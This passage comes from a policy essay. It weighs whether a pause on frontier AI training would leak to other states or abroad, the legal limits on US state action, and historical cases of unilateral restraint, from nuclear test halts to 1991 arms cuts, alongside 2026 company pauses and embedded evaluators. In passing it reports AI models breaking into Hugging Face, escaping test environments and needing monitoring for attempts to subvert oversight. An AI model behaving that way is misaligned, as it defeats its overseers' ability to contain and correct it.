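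The Californian result is more worrying for a state that restricts AI, because a company with spare capacity in another state barely has to move. AI work is also easier to relocate than steelmaking, since a steelmaker that moves has to ship its product back to its customers, while an AI company can serve them over the internet. The average leakage of 14% also comes from policies that raise production costs, and a ban gives companies a much stronger reason to leave than a moderate tax does.

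### How easily frontier training could move

A frontier developer needs researchers, chips and electricity, which can be in different places. Companies based in San Francisco already train models in other states. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced data centres in Texas and New York. A Californian ban on large training runs inside the state would barely affect these companies. A ban on California residents designing or supervising such runs would be harder to avoid, because companies would have to persuade hundreds of specialists to move, and some would resign or join a competitor. The legislature would also find it much harder to pass such a ban.

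Moving abroad is slower. A company needs a site with enough power, and even the fastest builders have taken about four months to put up a frontier data centre. It also needs advanced chips, which are mostly American designs, and the US government decides which countries may import them. The United States could therefore restrict training at home and block exports of the chips. It could also apply the restriction to American companies wherever they operate, as some of its economic sanctions do. Other countries have less control over these inputs, and American states can't control exports at all.

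An American company could still use computing capacity that already exists abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, with the approval of both governments. Every such project makes a later American restriction easier to avoid, unless the restriction also covers American companies' foreign sites.

Leakage also depends on how long the restriction lasts. Nobody would move a laboratory to avoid a three-month pause, because the move would take longer than the pause. A permanent ban, like the one proposed in the federal bill to ban superintelligence, would give developers and foreign governments years to arrange an alternative. Leakage would probably be low for a short national pause by the United States and high for a single state's limit on data centres. It would hardly matter for a European limit on training, since the strongest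 models come from the United States and China.

Relocated work might also be riskier. A company that moved to escape safety rules would be unlikely to choose a country with equally strict ones, and the host government might offer secrecy or demand access to the model's weights. But a developer that left the United States and kept its American customers would still face American market-access rules. The most effective arrangement would therefore combine limits on training with rules on market access. A government that limited training at home could also bar models whose developers had broken the same limit abroad, although this would not affect a model that its developer never sold.

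### What an American state may legally restrict

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The most useful precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, and farmers argued that California was regulating farms in Iowa. The Court upheld the law, which treated Californian and other farmers alike. But most of the justices kept an older test, under which a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly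 excessive" compared with its local benefits.

By the same reasoning, a state could probably refuse to let companies sell models that they had trained without specified safeguards. A testing requirement would be easier to defend than a demand that a company stop training everywhere. A state almost certainly could not forbid a company with no connection to the state from training in Texas. A ban on training within the state's own borders would be much easier to defend if it applied equally to local and outside companies. The Commerce Clause thus gives states the most freedom to adopt the kind of rule that companies can most easily avoid by training elsewhere.

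#### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but it has not passed a statute that does so for AI in general. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11 seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast.

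An executive order can direct federal lawyers and money, but it can't cancel a state's law. The Federal Trade Commission tried another route in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the matter by late November.

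The biggest threat to a state's restrictions on AI development would be a bill in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would have covered a state pause on training, and probably SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

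Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state limit on training doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so the bill might stop New York from requiring better incident reports while still letting it ban large training runs. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended that, and a court might read the three areas more broadly.

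On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the bill so that federal law would set only a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. This version has a better chance now that Democrats control the new House. Somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A company could argue that a state's pause protects nobody if the training moves to Texas, and the court would then need an estimate of how much training would leave the state.

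The President's order told officials drafting a national law not to propose overriding state rules on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. New York's data-centre moratorium is therefore at less risk from the federal government than the RAISE Act is.

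## Whether others have followed when one actor stopped first

Many proposals for acting alone assume that rivals may follow. Irving wants a company to pause and see whether others do the same, and the AI Futures Project hopes that China might copy American rules. Since the 1950s, governments have restricted their own weapons in the hope that others would follow, and cities and countries have restricted research that others were free to continue.

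### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race that required neither a treaty nor disarmament. One side would take a small conciliatory step and invite the other to reciprocate. If it did, the next step could be larger. Osgood called the method Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

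Under his rules, the side that goes first declares that it is trying to reduce tension. It announces each step in advance and takes it on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. It asks for a response but doesn't insist on a particular one, because the opponent may find a different concession easier. The other side must be able to check each step, and no step may destroy the first side's ability to retaliate or defend itself. If the other side doesn't respond, the first side continues with small steps for some time, since a suspicious opponent needs a while to decide that the offer is genuine. If the opponent takes advantage of a step, the first side resists firmly on that point and keeps offering steps elsewhere.

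In 1978, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory experiments on bargaining and found broad support for these ideas. But players in a laboratory can see each other's moves and have little to lose, so history is a better test.

GRIT fails if the other side never responds, uses the opening to get ahead, or promises to follow and then cheats. Success is harder to identify, because a rival that stops soon after the first side does may have stopped for its own reasons rather than in response.

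Irving's plan for a company resembles Osgood's, but it allows less time for others to respond. The company resumes training if its pause doesn't cause others to pause, whereas Osgood would continue for a while without a response. Osgood could wait because his steps were small enough to leave the country's defences intact, but an AI company that stops all its frontier training loses part of its lead every week.

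### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and over the next few years the government destroyed its stockpile. The United States had worked on these weapons since 1943, but it lost little by stopping. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, commanders doubted that they could control a disease on the battlefield, and Nixon's advisers feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

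Others did follow, at least formally. The Soviet Union had insisted that any treaty cover chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons under cover of a civilian drug and vaccine industry. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned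 its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans were hiding a programme too. Osgood's rule about checking was meant to prevent this failure. The United States had in fact stopped, but the Soviet Union couldn't see inside American laboratories and had little reason to believe Nixon.

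The renunciation was still probably a good decision for the United States, which gave up a weapon it didn't need and helped create a lasting norm against it. As a precedent for AI, the decision is much less encouraging, because commercial data centres could hide forbidden training the way vaccine factories hid weapons research.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

On March 31, 1958, just after completing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets gave up little by stopping then, because their scientists needed time to study the results anyway. The United States, which was about to begin a large series of its own, dismissed the offer as propaganda and went ahead with its tests.

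In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began on October 31. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing, but it resumed at the end of September because no other country had followed, and it set off its last bombs of the year in early November. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then all stopped for almost three years without a treaty. The first Soviet halt did not get the others to stop while it lasted, though it put pressure on Western governments whose citizens were already worried about radioactive fallout.

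Rivals could monitor the halt in nuclear testing from a distance, because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris around the world. Smaller experiments were easier to hide. American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out a few dozen in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive. These were far too small to count as ordinary tests, but they show how a country can keep working just below a limit it has accepted.

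The halt in nuclear testing ended suddenly. Eisenhower had said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume but would give notice. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and began the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have been preparing for a long time while the others kept to the halt. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere.

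Those eight months show the risk of pausing AI training in good faith. A company or country that does so may reassign its staff and rent out its computers, while a rival that secretly prepares can restart at full speed whenever it chooses. The United States learned from this, and when it later accepted a test ban, it promised to keep its laboratories and test sites ready.

The second attempt worked better. On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and announced talks in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days later, and with Britain they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of Osgood's approach in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967).

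Kennedy's announcement was only one cause of the 1963 test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis the previous October had badly frightened both him and Khrushchev, and their governments had been discussing a ban for years. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, since it prohibited tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both countries exploded more bombs after 1963 than before. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop weapons development. A pause on large training runs that leaves companies free to look for better methods could have a similarly limited effect.

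### The withdrawals of 1991

The clearest success came in 1991, when the Soviet Union promised nuclear cuts eight days after the United States did. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and invited the Soviet Union to respond. On October 5, Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Boris Yeltsin announced further reductions the following January.

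Bush's offer followed Osgood's rules closely, but circumstances were unusually favourable. With Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, short-range weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose, and the American military was willing to give them up. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and both governments feared that the Soviet Union would break up with nuclear weapons scattered across its republics, so Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring them back under control. By May 1992, all the tactical weapons outside Russia had been moved there.

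The exchange quickly removed thousands of weapons from service, but neither side inspected the other's cuts, so nobody could settle a later dispute about compliance. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not completely fulfilled its promises about ground-based weapons, and Russia still has many more tactical warheads than the United States.

### Genetic engineering in Cambridge

In the next case, the first mover was the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. Scientists had already paused some of these experiments in 1974 and then agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The city council was still not satisfied, and in July it asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology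 to stop experiments that required either of the two highest of four containment levels.

The council first asked for a three-month halt and later extended it. A board of local residents heard evidence from both sides and recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council adopted most of the board's advice as a city law, and the experiments could go ahead. The halt delayed one kind of research at the universities by about seven months, while less hazardous work continued, and no serious violation came to light.

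Research continued outside Cambridge. Harvard's Walter Gilbert was competing with groups in California to isolate the insulin gene, and a San Francisco team announced in May 1977 that it had copied the rat version. Nobody knows whether Gilbert would have been first without Cambridge's halt. Other towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, later adopted their own rules, so Cambridge's example did more to spread regulation than to spread a pause.

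The federal guidelines, which lasted longer, did push some work abroad. In 1978 Gilbert's team took an experiment with human insulin to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England because it couldn't find a suitable one in the United States. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the material.

The halt did not hurt Cambridge for long. Biotechnology companies moved in during the 1980s, and the city became one of the industry's main centres. The halt was short, had a clear way to end, and gave residents some confidence in the research. A city that halted frontier training for seven months could hope for the same benefits, but companies could train their models elsewhere.

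### Embryonic stem cells

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. The government first said there were more than 60, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Bush objected to destroying embryos and wasn't trying to get rivals to stop, so the case is a better test of whether research moves elsewhere after one country restricts it than of whether other countries adopt similar limits.

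Other governments mostly did not follow the United States. Britain had loosened its rules earlier that year, and Singapore, Israel and Sweden supported the research. Germany adopted a similar cut-off date for imported cell lines in 2002, but it had restricted embryo research since 1990. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist in San Francisco, announced his move to the University of Cambridge shortly before Bush's decision.

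*Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, gives the best estimate of how the 2001 limits on US federal funding affected embryonic stem cell research. It compared later papers that built on early discoveries in the field with papers that built on similar work in other fields. American output was 35 to 40% below the expected level after the policy began. Most of that gap arose between 2001 and 2003, and then it narrowed. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery.

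Money also came from elsewhere in the United States. In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, and private donors built separate laboratories so that scientists would not mix federal and private funds. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009. The restriction, which only withdrew a subsidy, therefore slowed American research for a few years but did not end it. Limiting public funds would affect frontier AI even less, because private companies pay for most of it. A ban on training would be much harder to offset with other money.

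### Embedded evaluators after Anthropic's pledge

AI companies began to test this themselves in September 2026, when Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman replied the same day, calling employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and writing that OpenAI would "do the same" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). Within a week, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cited statements by Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as calls for this kind of outside evaluation.

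Anthropic was the first to begin carrying out its promise. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed on November 16, 65 days after Altman's reply. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, whose tasks differ considerably.

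| Organisation | What it will do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for signs that models try to subvert oversight, with six people over four months |
| METR | Search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour |
| Transluce | Review the company's own alignment tests during a six-week pilot |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

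This access is useful, but it isn't what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

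The limits matter most for discovering what nobody thought to ask about. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms. Apollo can't publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain such restrictions publicly, so readers will at least be able to tell where the evidence is thin. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement.

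*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends a more demanding standard, with continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Apollo's four months and the six weeks in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* fall short of continuous assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, although he welcomes the research.

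Anthropic's pledge probably influenced OpenAI, since within hours Altman had endorsed the idea and promised to match it. Competition for a good reputation might explain such a quick reply, but Amodei's theory that good practices spread as companies compete for recruits can't. OpenAI had other reasons too. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it presented the November programme as a way to keep its promises under the White House Accord, which included outside audits. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

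Outside evaluation was also spreading before Anthropic made its September pledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pledge therefore sped up and deepened a practice that Anthropic's rivals had already accepted in a weaker form. It is the best evidence from 2026 that one AI company's voluntary step can change what another does, but admitting inspectors is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up training time.

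### Delays in training

On November 30, Anthropic revealed that it had put off pre-training its next model. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day in favour of future shared limits, but no other frontier company appears to have announced a matching delay in the first days after Anthropic's announcement. A few days is too short to judge whether others will follow. OpenAI took more than two months to turn Altman's reply about evaluators into signed agreements, and in 1958 a mutual halt to nuclear tests began seven months after the Soviet announcement.

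Anthropic also made its step hard to match. Under Osgood's approach, the company would have announced the delay in advance and said what response it hoped for. Anthropic instead disclosed it near the end of the first month and asked Congress, rather than any particular rival, to act. A competitor that wanted to respond would have to guess whether to postpone a training run, adopt the 14-day wait or move researchers to safety work. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, it could say which of these would persuade it to wait longer.

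The size of the step is closer to what Osgood had in mind. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up between a tenth and a quarter of a lead that size, so the United States could still respond if China took advantage. If an American rival were three months behind Anthropic, six weeks would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead.

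OpenAI stopped some training before Anthropic did, in August and again in September, but it did so to deal with its own containment failures rather than to invite others to join. There is no sign that Anthropic delayed in response to those pauses.

Several companies can slow down at the same time without following one another. In August, Siegler compared the leading laboratories to racing drivers who hold their positions behind a safety car, though he noted that they had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). All of them had just learned of the July break-in, and the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release. Either could have made every company more cautious at once. Evidence that one company's pause caused another's would have to come from a rival that stopped when it had no incident of its own to deal with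 and no new rule to obey.

An earlier case shows that others can't follow an actor's restraint if they don't know about it. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race, and did not tell the public at the time. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### China's response

American calls in September for a slowdown did not persuade Beijing. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing also described the calls as part of a "Cold War playbook".

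Beijing had reason to be suspicious. In his essay, Amodei called for global cooperation, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Osgood's rules allow a country to protect its strength while it makes concessions, so export controls don't rule out an offer of restraint. But the country that moves first is supposed to present its steps as an attempt to reduce tension, and Amodei also presented pacing as something to do while keeping China behind.

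China did not reject the idea of controlling AI risks. Castillo and Chan mention that Xi Jinping had called for a global framework for AI governance, and that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wanted to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. Such statements are easy to make, and they don't show that China would slow its own developers. But they suggest that Chinese leaders have some worries of their own, which an American offer could appeal to.

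Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on August 31 that US and Chinese officials already expected to hold talks on AI before Xi's state visit to the United States on September 24. After the visit, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, as Amodei notes with approval.

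A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack by the other, but it would not slow AI development. Washington and Moscow agreed to their hotline in 1963, less than two months before the test ban. But the hotline agreement did not require either side to give up anything, and governments can agree to a hotline and go no further. Nothing announced from the September contacts limits how fast either country develops AI.

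We can infer little from these events about whether China would follow if the United States paused. President Trump refused to slow American development, so Beijing was responding to an essay by the head of a private company, not to a step by the US government. John Strand, who runs an American cybersecurity firm, told TechRadar that restrictions by individual companies or countries would be very hard to maintain until both governments and the main laboratories were negotiating together. He may be right, but nobody has tested this.

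Lifland and the AI Futures Project propose a test. The United States would pause AI research before negotiating, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This is close to Osgood's approach, except that a pause on all AI research is a large first step. With a smaller one, the United States would give up less of its lead if China did nothing, though China might also take the gesture less seriously.

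### What the successful cases share with AI

The successful first movers usually gave up something they could do without. Rivals believed them most readily when they could observe the result for themselves. The table includes the AI cases for comparison.

| First step | Value of what the first mover gave up | How easily rivals could check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1958 | Low at first | Easily, for large tests | Refused, then joined a mutual halt after seven months |
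| American biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Hardly at all | Signed a treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| American tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Moderate | Easily | Signed a treaty within two months |
| American short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Only in part | Promised similar cuts within eight days |
| Anthropic's evaluators, 2026 | Low | Partly, from published reports | OpenAI adopted a narrower version |
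| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Moderate to high | Hardly, without evaluators | No matching delay in the first days |

Frontier AI is much more valuable to the countries and companies that develop it than nuclear artillery was to the American army in 1991. It could bring them both military power and large profits, and a company that stops has no substitute as good as underground testing was for the nuclear powers. Only a small restriction on frontier development would therefore resemble the past concessions, which sacrificed little.

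Checking whether others have stopped AI development is also harder than it was for nuclear tests. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Evaluators can tell if a company gives them enough access, but the United States and China have no such arrangement.

Nixon and Bush controlled the weapons they gave up and met little domestic resistance, and the Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19. In 2026, AI companies and many of their employees say they want AI development to slow, but the President does not. A company can slow down without his support, but a national pause would need his cooperation or a Congress able to override him.

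One feature of the 1991 case may carry over better to AI. Gorbachev wanted to secure his own weapons whatever the Americans did, and AI developers likewise have reason to fear their own systems. A rival whose models keep escaping from test environments might welcome an excuse to stop, but one that believes its models are under control, even mistakenly, will have less use for it.

### Why famous cases mislead

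People remember the exchange of 1991 because it worked, so a list of well-known precedents tends to make unilateral restraint look more effective than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 first steps succeed, and historians write about all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures. Half the cases they describe will be successes, although the real success rate is one in ten.

In several other cases, one country held back first and others did not follow. Britain reduced its battleship programme in 1906, partly to encourage an arms agreement at the coming Hague peace conference, but in 1908 Germany passed a law to build battleships faster. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed the commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel, which produces plutonium that can be used in bombs. He hoped other countries would reconsider their plans, but France, Britain and Japan continued with theirs. Gorbachev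 stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half from August 1985, but the United States kept testing throughout.

The reprocessing case may be the closest to AI, because the technology had commercial as well as military uses and America's allies thought they needed it. It is also less famous than the biological weapons treaty or the withdrawals of 1991. The bias can also lead historians to undercount cases where restraint spread, since a rival that quietly drops a dangerous project after seeing another do so may leave no public record. Without a list of all attempts, including those nobody noticed, historians can't calculate how often restraint spreads.
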